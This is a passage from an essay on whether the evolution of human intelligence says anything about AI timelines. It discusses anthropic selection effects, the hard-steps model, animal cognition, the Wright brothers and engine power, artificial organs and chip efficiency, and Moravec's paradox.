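Language may be one trait that was very hard to evolve. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, discuss the theory that human language rests on a single mental operation, which joins two items into a set and can then join that set to something else. This allows sentences inside sentences. If the operation required a particular combination of gene variants, none useful alone, that combination might almost never have arisen.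 Other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection, much as eyes did, in which case it required no such luck.

 

A more serious problem is that engineers don't start with an ape's abilities. The short distance from ape to human helps only once they have built most of those abilities, and roboticists have often found abilities humans share with other animals, such as walking, harder to build than reasoning.

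### What every observer finds

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments assume that producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution. The evidence for this assumption is that evolution did it on Earth. The main objection is that we could not have observed anything else, because there are no observers on planets where intelligence never evolved.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to look at the evidence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two extreme possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems improve smoothly to human level on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet.

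Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Bats have sonar, and it's reasonable to infer that sonar isn't absurdly hard to evolve, because people could easily have lived on a planet without it. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, because people could only have lived on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however hard that was.

The size of the mistake depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Philosophers have not settled this, but there are two leading proposals.

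Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would discover this on heads, but only one person in a hundred would on tails. The discovery therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

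If the class is instead all evolved intelligent beings, 100% of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it is easy or hard to evolve. Our own existence is therefore no evidence that it is easy. Facts that did not have to be true for us to exist can still be evidence. For example, finding sonar on Earth would favour the hypothesis that it appears on 100% of planets with observers over the hypothesis that it appears on 1% of them, by 100 to 1.

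Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories with many observers. In Shulman's illustration, a radio host tosses a coin and calls one number from the directory on heads, or a hundred numbers on tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. In the same way, a universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains far more beings like us, so our existence makes that universe far more likely.

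Under this assumption, Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if easy and hard evolution seemed equally likely beforehand, easy evolution becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Even biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But the assumption doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and alien civilisations might have reached the Earth before humans evolved.

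Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, and anyone who accepts it can consider the objection answered. But the assumption implies that someone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. The radio example also seems more convincing than the assumption it illustrates, because you would have existed even if the phone hadn't rung and could have noticed that it didn't, whereas nobody can notice that they don't exist. It seems unwise to base a forecast on a principle that so little evidence can count against.

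### Why four billion years does not measure difficulty

Even if our existence can't show how hard intelligence is to evolve, the time it took might. Humans appeared after about four billion years of life, and the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex organisms in about another billion. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains that it is odd for the time humans took to appear to be so close to the total time the Earth is habitable, because different processes drive the evolution of life and of stars.

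In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet, and if it usually took about as long, that would be a remarkable coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, it never evolves on most planets, and on the few where it does, it probably appears late in the time available. Carter concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

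Carter's model assumes that intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". The origin of life and the first complex cells are common candidates.

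The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain a strange consequence of the model. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. You hear only about those who finish. In Hanson's example of a success, the three hardest locks took about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. You can't tell from these times which lock takes one hour on average and which takes a hundred, because anyone who spent several hours on a lock ran out of time.

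The same reasoning gives a formula. Let T be the time for which a planet stays habitable, and let β be the expected wait for a hard step once the previous one has happened. The chance of the step in any one year is then about 1/β. If β is much longer than T, that chance is nearly the same for every year in the window. For n hard steps, the probability of any particular set of dates in the right order is therefore roughly proportional to:

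1/β₁ × 1/β₂ × … × 1/βₙ

The dates themselves do not appear in this product. It determines how few planets complete all the steps, but among the planets that do, every ordered set of dates is about equally likely. The dates behave like n points dropped at random onto a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, which have the same average length:

expected gap = T / (n + 1)

If n hard steps are all completed within a window, the expected time left after the last one is the window's length divided by n + 1. The Earth's window is about 5.5 billion years, with about one billion left. Setting 5.5 / (n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, so the best estimate is four or five hard steps.

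The table applies the model to four equally difficult steps in a window of 5.5 billion years. The top row shows easier steps for comparison.

| Expected wait for each step | Chance that a planet completes all four in time | Average time left on planets that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 billion years | 99% | 3.3 billion years |
| 5.5 billion years | 1 in 53 | 1.26 billion years |
| 55 billion years | 1 in 260,000 | 1.11 billion years |
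| 550 billion years | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1.10 billion years |
| 5.5 million billion years | 1 in 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.10 billion years |

Each step is a million times harder in the bottom row than in the second, but successful planets have nearly the same amount of time left. Our late arrival is therefore some evidence against four easy steps, but we can't use it to distinguish moderately hard steps from steps that almost never happen.

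The number of steps is also uncertain. Carter first suggested one or two, because he thought the Earth would remain habitable for about five billion more years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later estimates of four and of five or six, and one analysis that could not rule out twelve. Much larger numbers fit the timing badly, because the chance of completing all n steps within the first 80% of the window is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. If the model is right, our ancestors could have depended on luck for a handful of steps, but not for hundreds.

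This removes one simple reason to expect a long wait for AI, which is that evolution took four billion years to produce human intelligence. If evolution had to get through a few hard steps, the total time would be about the same whether intelligence was fairly improbable or almost impossible. For the same reason, evolution needing only four billion years doesn't show that AI must be easy.

Benson-Tilsen's version of the long-wait case holds up better because it depends on how many ideas organisms contain, not on how long they took to evolve. The model limits only the number of hard steps, and a step counts as easy even if it typically takes a planet full of organisms 50 million years. Thousands of such steps could have happened in parallel, and each might involve an idea that engineers would have to find for themselves.

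The model does support short timelines in one respect. If the last of five hard steps occurred as humans appeared, the other four could have occurred at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them occurred in the six million years since the split from chimpanzees is about 4 × 0.006 / 4.5, or half of 1%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred since then. Earlier hard steps may matter little to engineers, who already have computers and don't need to invent cells. But one hard step could still be a formidable obstacle if it was the one that made human thought possible.

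### Intelligence in other animals

Better evidence comes from animals outside our ancestry. A selection effect guarantees that every step necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. When lineages evolve the same ability independently (convergent evolution), that ability probably isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve from the point where they separated.

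The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have large nervous systems for their size, and they remember, use tools and communicate by sight. The line that led to crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

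A more recent paper, *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, also finds that complex brains arose more than once. It concludes that vertebrates, arthropods, and the group of molluscs that includes octopuses, the lineages with the most complex cognition, acquired the crucial traits independently. High-resolution eyes were among the most important of these traits, because processing their images required much more computation.

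A second origin is strong evidence that an evolutionary step isn't extremely improbable, because such a step would be unlikely to happen twice. If a step takes a trillion years on average, the chance that it happens again within a given billion years is about one in a thousand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that multicellular life is thought to have evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically improbable. Chalmers also accepts that selection effects do not undercut the evidence from octopuses.

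The evidence could still be misleading in several ways. A crow's brain may work in a way that could never develop into a human-level mind, just as a chess program beats every human at chess but is of little use for anything else. The animals may also have inherited the same lucky advantage. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. That wormlike ancestor might also have had an unusual kind of nervous system that happened to be easy to enlarge. If most planets quickly evolve a worse kind, which then fills every niche, we could not tell from the timing of events on Earth.

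Crows and elephants may also have benefited from the same later stroke of luck. Some older fossil estimates suggest that the brains of land animals barely grew relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and started to do so only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Intelligent birds and mammals might then owe their success to the same catastrophe, although this would be harder to argue for octopuses, which live in the sea.

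Finally, the absence of any other living species at human level is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, because humans have taken over the niche. Our species may have helped to drive its closest relatives extinct, and the first species to reach that level might usually prevent a second from following.

Shulman is left with three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are simple nervous systems. There may be a hard step between animals such as crows and humans. Or the common ancestor's nervous system may have been a lucky design that could be extended, in which case engineers might struggle to find a design that improves as it grows. Artificial neural networks have since improved over many orders of magnitude of computation, so this is less of a worry, at least for the abilities they have gained. A hard step just below human level is more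 difficult to rule out, and would mean a machine as clever as a crow could still be far from AGI.

### Luck or a slow atmosphere

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of the major evolutionary transitions to try to estimate how improbable they were. They started with a very broad range of possibilities, in which the expected wait for each transition could be anything from the time a bacterium takes to divide to 10¹⁰ billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that observers could arise only on a planet where the transitions came early enough.

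One calculation used the dates of three transitions: the origin of life, the first cells with a nucleus, and intelligence. It started with a 27% probability that a planet like the Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Updating on the dates reduced that probability to 0.2%. The dates make rapid transitions unlikely, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of a trillion trillion years.

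The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends heavily on the longest expected waits one is willing to consider. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and calculate that they would have to rule out expected waits of more than about 40 billion years to assign even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than 10% chance of evolving on a planet like ours. They consider that limit unreasonably strict. They also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would reverse their conclusion.

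Even if the result is right, it concerns the rarity of intelligent *life*. The origin of life could account for all of that rarity, so intelligence might evolve easily wherever complex animals exist. Engineers trying to replicate intelligence would not need to recreate the origin of life.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to what the model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable.

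But an event can be unique without being improbable. The first organisms to make an innovation may occupy the niche and keep later ones out, or they may change the environment in a way that prevents the innovation from happening again. Other origins may also have left no trace. Algae and plants capture sunlight with structures descended from bacteria that an ancient cell took in more than a billion years ago. The ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, independently did something very similar around 100 million years ago. Before discovering this, biologists had long believed that such an event had happened only once. Only three such species of amoeba are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of them.

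Mills and colleagues also offer a reason for humans' late arrival, which Carter had thought hard to find. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and oxygen has reliably been that high for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Open fires need still more. On this account, the next evolutionary transition could not happen until oxygen rose, and it then happened without extraordinary luck.

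Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea, in which the last transitions could not begin until oxygen levels had risen. Faster rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the probability remained on rates that would give a planet less than one chance in a trillion. Late oxygen therefore does not rule out extreme luck, though this result doesn't show that luck was needed. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, and nobody knows whether it was.

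Telescopes may eventually help decide between the two accounts. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old planets that resemble the Earth. The answer matters a great deal for the search for alien life but much less for AI, because on either account most of the four billion years passed in waiting for a lucky cell or breathable air, and engineers don't have to wait for either.

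## The case that a machine need not copy biology: flight and artificial organs

The third view is that evolution is a poor guide to when machines will reach human-level intelligence, because they needn't copy biology. Its supporters usually cite the aeroplane, which doesn't flap its wings and which people built before they properly understood how birds stay up.

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) works through this example in detail. It is about transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system could be worse than people at some things, so not all of Kokotajlo's conclusions apply to human-level intelligence.

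### Why a complicated brain is weak evidence

Kokotajlo objects to a common type of argument that AI is a long way off. People who make it point to a property that matters to how the brain works, then say that nobody knows how to build it into a machine and that evolution took a long time to produce it. He replies that people could say all this even if AI were close. If engineers needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, with ten times as much training, human brains would still be as complicated as they are.

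Kokotajlo's reasons concern the limits on evolution. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth even harder. Ten times as much learning would require a much longer childhood, with more chances to be eaten. Evolution could easily try small refinements, though, since millions of animals were living and dying anyway. We should therefore expect brains to be full of instincts and special-purpose tricks that make up for limited size and experience. Some of the complexity may not serve intelligence at all. A brilliant animal with no inborn desires might never reproduce, and Kokotajlo suggests that perhaps most of the brain's complexity is there to prevent that.

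As with the evidence from our own existence, what matters is how probable the observation is under each hypothesis:

odds of easy to hard, afterwards = odds beforehand × P(complicated brain | easy) / P(complicated brain | hard)

Suppose evolution was certain to produce a complicated brain if AI is hard to build, and 98% likely to if AI is easy to build. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI is easy to build should then lower that to 49.5% on learning that the brain is complicated. If the chance of a complicated brain in the easy case were only 50%, they should lower it to 33%. Kokotajlo gives about five good reasons to think the 98% figure is much closer to the truth.

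That removes a piece of evidence for a long wait without showing that the wait is short. Kokotajlo accepts that a better argument could succeed if it established two things: that a machine needs the property in question, and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have enough computation. (Benson-Tilsen's comparison with synthetic bacteria is, in effect, an attempt at the second.)

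He applies this to learning. The fact that people learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do proves little by itself. A person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled, but a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon starve, and aeroplanes still fly. A stronger argument that the gap matters starts from the jobs that would transform the world if machines did them, such as running companies or designing chips. These jobs offer few examples to learn from, and a slow learner would make expensive mistakes while its knowledge went out of date. Researchers have also tried for decades to make machines learn from fewer examples. Bigger networks do need fewer, but according to this argument, if the trend continued they would still need more than people do even after growing by several more orders of magnitude.

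Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He had made up its premises without checking them, and he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that energy efficiency or steering would delay flight for a long time. A reader later pointed to EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as a sign that the problem was being solved faster than expected. But Atari games are a narrow test, and language models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

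### What held up powered flight

Kokotajlo also draws the more positive lesson that the date of an invention may depend mostly on one or two quantities. For flight, he guessed that the quantity was an engine's power-to-weight ratio. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. An assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for other engines of the period. Their ratios rose over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the date of the first flights. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight and experiment decided who did it first.

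For AI, he proposes neural network size and training length. The milestone corresponding to bird muscle would be a network the size of a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. When he wrote, the largest networks were about a thousandth of that size.

The graph leaves out many engines because Nanjajjar could not find figures for them, plots some steam engines with the weight of a whole locomotive, and includes bird muscle from only one species. None of this seems likely to change the overall pattern much. A bigger limitation is that flight is a single case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence about AI.

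In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that flight involved three problems: wings, power, and balance and steering. He thought the third was the main difficulty, because men already knew how to make good enough wings and engines. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s, but nobody could balance or steer it. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, had made about two thousand glides in five years but had only about five hours of practice in total.

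Octave Chanute, who introduced the talk, gave figures that fit Kokotajlo's account better. The lightest steam engine weighed 10 pounds per horsepower in 1901, down from 60 fifteen years earlier. Internal combustion engines had come down to between 12½ and 15 pounds. Chanute said this was why engineers, who had long avoided flight, now had some hope.

Samuel Langley, the Wrights' main rival and the head of the Smithsonian Institution, concentrated on the engine. His assistant Charles Manly built one that weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, and according to Google Arts & Culture, no engine in the world beat that ratio until 1906. Langley's aircraft still crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. According to *Langley Aerodrome A*, he had simply enlarged his successful models, and neither their structure nor their controls worked at full size.

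The Wrights took the problems in the opposite order. They had full control over their gliders by 1902, according to Centennial of Flight's *What's the Wright amount of power?*, and only then built an engine. They went from first design to running engine in about two months, according to Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*. The engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed between 140 and 180 pounds, or 12 to 15 pounds per horsepower. Langley's engine was therefore at least five times as good by Kokotajlo's measure, but his aircraft still failed to fly.

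So power was necessary, but beyond a certain point more power could not make up for not knowing how to steer. That point may have come some years before 1903. *The “Air-Runners”* describes a 6.4-pound, 1.1-horsepower steam engine that Langley's team had by 1894 for his models. Such a small engine doesn't prove that anyone could have built a full-sized one, but it suggests that engines were nearly ready about a decade before people flew. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade roughly holds because two bicycle makers solved the control problem in about three years, and no one could have predicted that from the graph in 1894.

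Kokotajlo thinks enough extra power would have made even control easier, since inventors could have used cruder designs. He illustrated this with an imaginary U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. A commenter pointed out that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, because the thrust tilts along with it. Kokotajlo conceded the mistake but kept the general point. The error is small but awkward, because it concerns control, the problem Langley had failed to solve with a better engine.

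Another commenter applied the same reasoning to nuclear fusion. Controlling the hot gas has turned out to be most of the problem there, though temperature and pressure might seem to be the key quantities and control a detail to work out later. Experimental reactors have long been hotter than the centre of the Sun. An optimist about flight in 1895 and an optimist about fusion in 1955 could both have pointed to a quantity that was improving fast and a control problem that was still open. Powered flight came eight years later, but practical fusion power has still not arrived.

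Others noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be easier. One asked how anybody could know whether AI is now in the age of the Wright brothers or of Leonardo da Vinci, who understood birds better than anyone of his time but lived four centuries before the Wrights. We can answer that question for flight with Kokotajlo's graph only because we now know where the threshold was.

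### The 1903 editorial and its arithmetic

Langley's first crash, on 7 October 1903, prompted a *New York Times* editorial two days later, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer used the evolution of birds to estimate how long it would take to invent a flying machine. He supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to fly easily, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics working together continuously might then build a flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew on 17 December, 69 days after the editorial appeared (Funnell, 2025, *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*).

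The writer made two errors with opposite effects on his estimate. He assumed that evolution was much faster than it is, which made the estimate too short, and that engineers were a thousand times slower than evolution, which made it too long. He reasoned that a bird's body improves through its efforts to fly, while wood and canvas are passive. He had this backwards, because engineers improve their designs by trying and animals don't evolve that way. If he had known that wings took millions of years to evolve, multiplying by a thousand would have given him billions of years for the aeroplane.

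It is tempting to correct his method and use it again. Flight gives a measure of how much faster engineers are than evolution, which one could then apply to intelligence:

time to engineer intelligence = time to evolve intelligence × (time to engineer flight / time to evolve flight)

Fossils don't establish how long flight took to evolve, so we assume 50 million years. How long engineers took depends on the starting point. The Wright brothers took about four years from the spring of 1899, when Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian about flight, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*. The total is about a hundred years if counted from George Cayley's first fixed-wing designs, around 1800, and about four hundred if counted from Leonardo.

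| Time engineers took over flight | Years of evolution per year of engineering | Estimate from the first nervous systems (600 million years) | Estimate from the split with chimpanzees (6 million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (the Wrights) | 12.5 million | 48 years | 6 months |
| 100 years (since Cayley) | 500,000 | 1,200 years | 12 years |
| 400 years (since Leonardo) | 125,000 | 4,800 years | 48 years |

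Changing the starting point changes the figures in each row by a factor of 100, which in the middle row is the difference between 1,200 years and 12. Changing when the inventors are taken to have started changes the figures in each column by another factor of 100. If flight took 200 million years to evolve, all six figures fall to a quarter of their value.

Checking the estimates against history doesn't make the method more convincing. Researchers have worked on AI since 1956, which is already longer than four of the six estimates. Anyone who thinks AGI hasn't arrived must reject those four or count from a later date, perhaps when computers became fast enough. Kokotajlo would presumably count from a later date, but then the forecast would come from the history of computers rather than the evolution of wings.

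### Aircraft compared with animals

The precedents may be more useful for judging how good a machine has to be, compared with its living counterpart, before it is worth having. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with a varied set of aircraft, now ten, to learn about artificial minds. Its first measure is the distance flown on a given amount of energy, which favours anything tiny. Its second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, which takes into account how much weight is being moved. The table gives the middle estimates for both animals and five of the aircraft.

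| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

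In the original version, the animals came first on both measures. On the measure that includes mass, the albatross beat the best machine, the Boeing 747, by a factor of between 1.7 and 7.7. On distance, the butterfly led the machines by a factor of about 11,000. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won". In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, a very light solar-powered drone, which was 50 times better than the albatross on the first measure and cut the butterfly's lead on the second to a factor of about 200.

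The reversal probably doesn't mean what it seems to. In level flight the energy an aircraft needs depends on its glide ratio, the distance it can glide for each metre of height it loses. Even with a perfect motor:

mass × distance / energy = glide ratio / 9.8

A score of 111.7 would therefore require a glide ratio of about 1,100, whereas the best gliders manage around 70. The Zephyr must have been flying mostly on energy left out of its score, and AI Impacts does say that it excluded gains from sunlight and wind. The albatross and the butterfly also get energy from moving air. So the omission inflates the three highest scores in the table, and the comparison gives no clear winner.

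AI Impacts regards its results as weak evidence because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were designed purely for these measures. Still, the Wright Flyer was good enough to start an industry, though it was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross even after accounting for mass. If AI follows that pattern, the first machines to match people at important work may use far more energy than a brain.

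### Artificial organs and computer chips

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a rougher comparison across a wider range of machines in an informal document from around 2018. He thought the typical human-made device needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as its biological counterpart for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs added a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He found the gaps surprisingly small and consistent.

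His summary doesn't always agree with the calculations behind it, so the table below shows both.

| Machine and measure | Christiano's summary | His calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, energy used | 1,000 times worse | 100 to 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, energy used | 10 to 100 times worse | Less than 20 times worse |
| Solar panel, efficiency | 10 times better | "A little bit" better |
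| Solar panel, time to repay its energy cost | 10,000 times worse | About 8,000 times worse |
| Storing energy as fuel, time to repay its energy cost | 100 times worse | Over 1,000 times worse |
| V100 processor, FLOPS per watt | 10 to 100 times worse | About 30 times worse |
| V100 processor, energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse | About 100,000 times worse |
| Light sensor, overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse | About 1,000 times worse |
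| Locomotion, energy used | 100 times worse | None given |

Some of the inputs are guesses. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of up to 170 watts. Christiano didn't know how much energy kidneys use, so he estimated half a watt from their share of the body's weight. But kidneys use much more energy for their weight than most tissue, something like 8% of the body's resting energy, or about 6 watts. With that figure, the machine uses under 30 times as much power as the kidneys, rather than over 300 times. However, dialysis does only part of a kidney's job, since it cleans the blood for a few hours at a time and produces none of the kidney's hormones.

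The manufacturing figures are even less reliable. Christiano usually estimated the energy used to make a machine by converting its price at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, as if all the money spent on wages, research and profit had bought electricity. For a living organ, he counted roughly the food energy in its tissue. He acknowledged that this could make evolution look up to ten times better than it is.

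A more serious problem is that his sample includes only organs that engineers have managed to imitate, so it will naturally suggest that imitation is feasible. He noted that many organs have no artificial version, sometimes because a device 100 times less efficient than the natural organ would be useless inside a patient, so nobody tries to make one. He thought that nobody had described many of the liver's functions well enough to replicate them, and he worried that this might be true of precisely the hardest things biology does.

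The processor row bears most directly on AI, and the gap it shows has narrowed since Christiano wrote. He credited Nvidia's V100 chip with 50 trillion operations a second for 300 watts, and the brain with 1,000 trillion for 20 watts, so the brain did 300 times as many operations per watt. He then cut this gap to about 30, partly because the chip calculates more precisely and moves more data around than an imitation brain would need to. Nvidia's own peak figure for the V100, from 2017, is 125 trillion operations a second. For the B200, announced in 2024, it is about 2,250 trillion at the same precision, for 1,000 watts. The B200 therefore does a little over five times as many operations per watt as the V100, which would reduce Christiano's gap of 30 to about 6. This progress is slower than the tenfold gain every five years that he estimated for the period before 2018, a rate that would have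 produced a gain of about 25 times.

This depends on how much computation a brain performs. If it performs the 10²⁰ FLOPS or more that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders propose, the gap is at least 100,000 times larger, and improvements in chips are unlikely to close it soon. However, their figure is for the computation needed to imitate neurons closely.

If Christiano's general pattern holds, inefficiency alone wouldn't keep such a machine off the market. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs a dollar an hour at his price for electricity. The hardware would add about $1.40 an hour over five years, based on his estimate that twenty V100s, his equivalent of one brain, cost about $60,000 to make. Most skilled workers cost much more than that. These figures leave out the cost of finding and training the right system, which the comparison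 with artificial kidneys and hearts doesn't help to estimate.

There may also be no general pattern. *Moore's Law*, quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, includes the objection that telescopes form images in the same way as eyes but differ from them by so many orders of magnitude that comparing the two is pointless. An AI algorithm might likewise be many orders of magnitude more or less efficient than the brain. Christiano's table, with entries from ten times better than biology to 10,000 times worse, doesn't rule this out. The table is better evidence that machines can be useful without being efficient than that their efficiency will be within any particular range of biology's.

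### How far flight resembles intelligence

Flight was unusually simple to test, because a few witnesses on a beach could tell whether a machine stayed up under its own power with someone steering it. Even so, many Americans disbelieved the first reports, partly, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*, because eminent scientists had argued in print that such a machine was impossible. The aircraft of December 1903 could not yet turn, as American Heritage notes, and its longest flight covered 852 feet. Someone who required an aircraft to turn would have dated the invention a year or so later. Experts disagree much more widely about whether AGI has arrived.

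The test was also narrow. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds and carry heavier loads, but after 123 years no machine has a sparrow's full range of abilities, which includes landing on a twig, living off what it finds and healing a damaged wing. The usual definition of human-level intelligence, which covers "virtually any cognitive task", is closer to matching that full range than to the Wrights' 852-foot flight. The precedent therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim about transformative AI, which could be a powerful research tool with large gaps elsewhere, better than it supports the same claim about AGI.

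The physics of flight was only partly understood when the Wrights began. According to the published tables, their 1900 glider should have carried a man in a 21 mph wind with its wings tilted at 3 degrees, but it needed nearly 20 degrees in a 25 mph wind. The brothers did know which quantities mattered, such as lift and drag, and could measure them by flying the glider as a kite with a spring balance attached. That let them solve most of the problem before risking a powered flight.

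AI researchers have a partial equivalent. They can measure how well a neural network predicts text, and they know this improves fairly smoothly as the network and its training grow. But no formula can tell them from that score whether a network could run a company, so they don't know whether the score is comparable to lift or only to engine size.

AI developers have an advantage over the builders of artificial organs. Replacing a liver requires knowing what a liver does, but developers can train a neural network using only examples of good performance, or a way to check the results, without specifying the method it learns. Examples and checks are plentiful in programming and mathematics. For work such as judging which research project is worth two years of effort, good examples are rare and results come late, so AI developers are closer to the position of people trying to build an artificial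 liver.

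## Whether the abilities that took longest to evolve are the hardest to engineer

Evolution may also explain why AI has advanced furthest in programming and mathematics. Since the 1970s, roboticists have noticed that computers do well at things people find hard, such as algebra and chess, and badly at things any toddler can do, such as picking up a block. Hans Moravec thought this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, was explained by how long ago each ability evolved. If he was right, we might be able to use the history of life to predict the order in which machines will acquire human abilities, even if we can't predict when.

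### The paradox and its explanation

Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 computers could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. He estimates that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

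His explanation is that for hundreds of millions of years our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Rational thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and selection has hardly begun to improve it. We think seeing is easier than chess because everyone sees well and very few people play chess well.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued from the evolutionary timeline that reasoning, language and expertise are "all rather simple" for a creature that already has "the essence of being and reacting". He meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and to sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) dates single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing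 to less than 5,000. Brooks therefore wanted researchers to first build robots that sense and act, and add reasoning later.

The timeline supports this idea less well than it seems to. By Brooks's own dates, about 3 billion of life's 3.5 billion years passed before vertebrates appeared, and for most of that time nothing alive had a nervous system. Far more of the time went into the evolution of cells than into the evolution of seeing and moving. The hard-steps model also gives a reason not to judge a step's difficulty by how long it took.

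Brooks considered another explanation, that progress sped up because the ability to use symbols had evolved, so AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots built around sensing. That was a fair point about robots, but language models have since learned to reason from text without a body. Their success counts against Brooks's advice, though perhaps not entirely against his theory, since the people who wrote the text had bodies and described what they saw and did.

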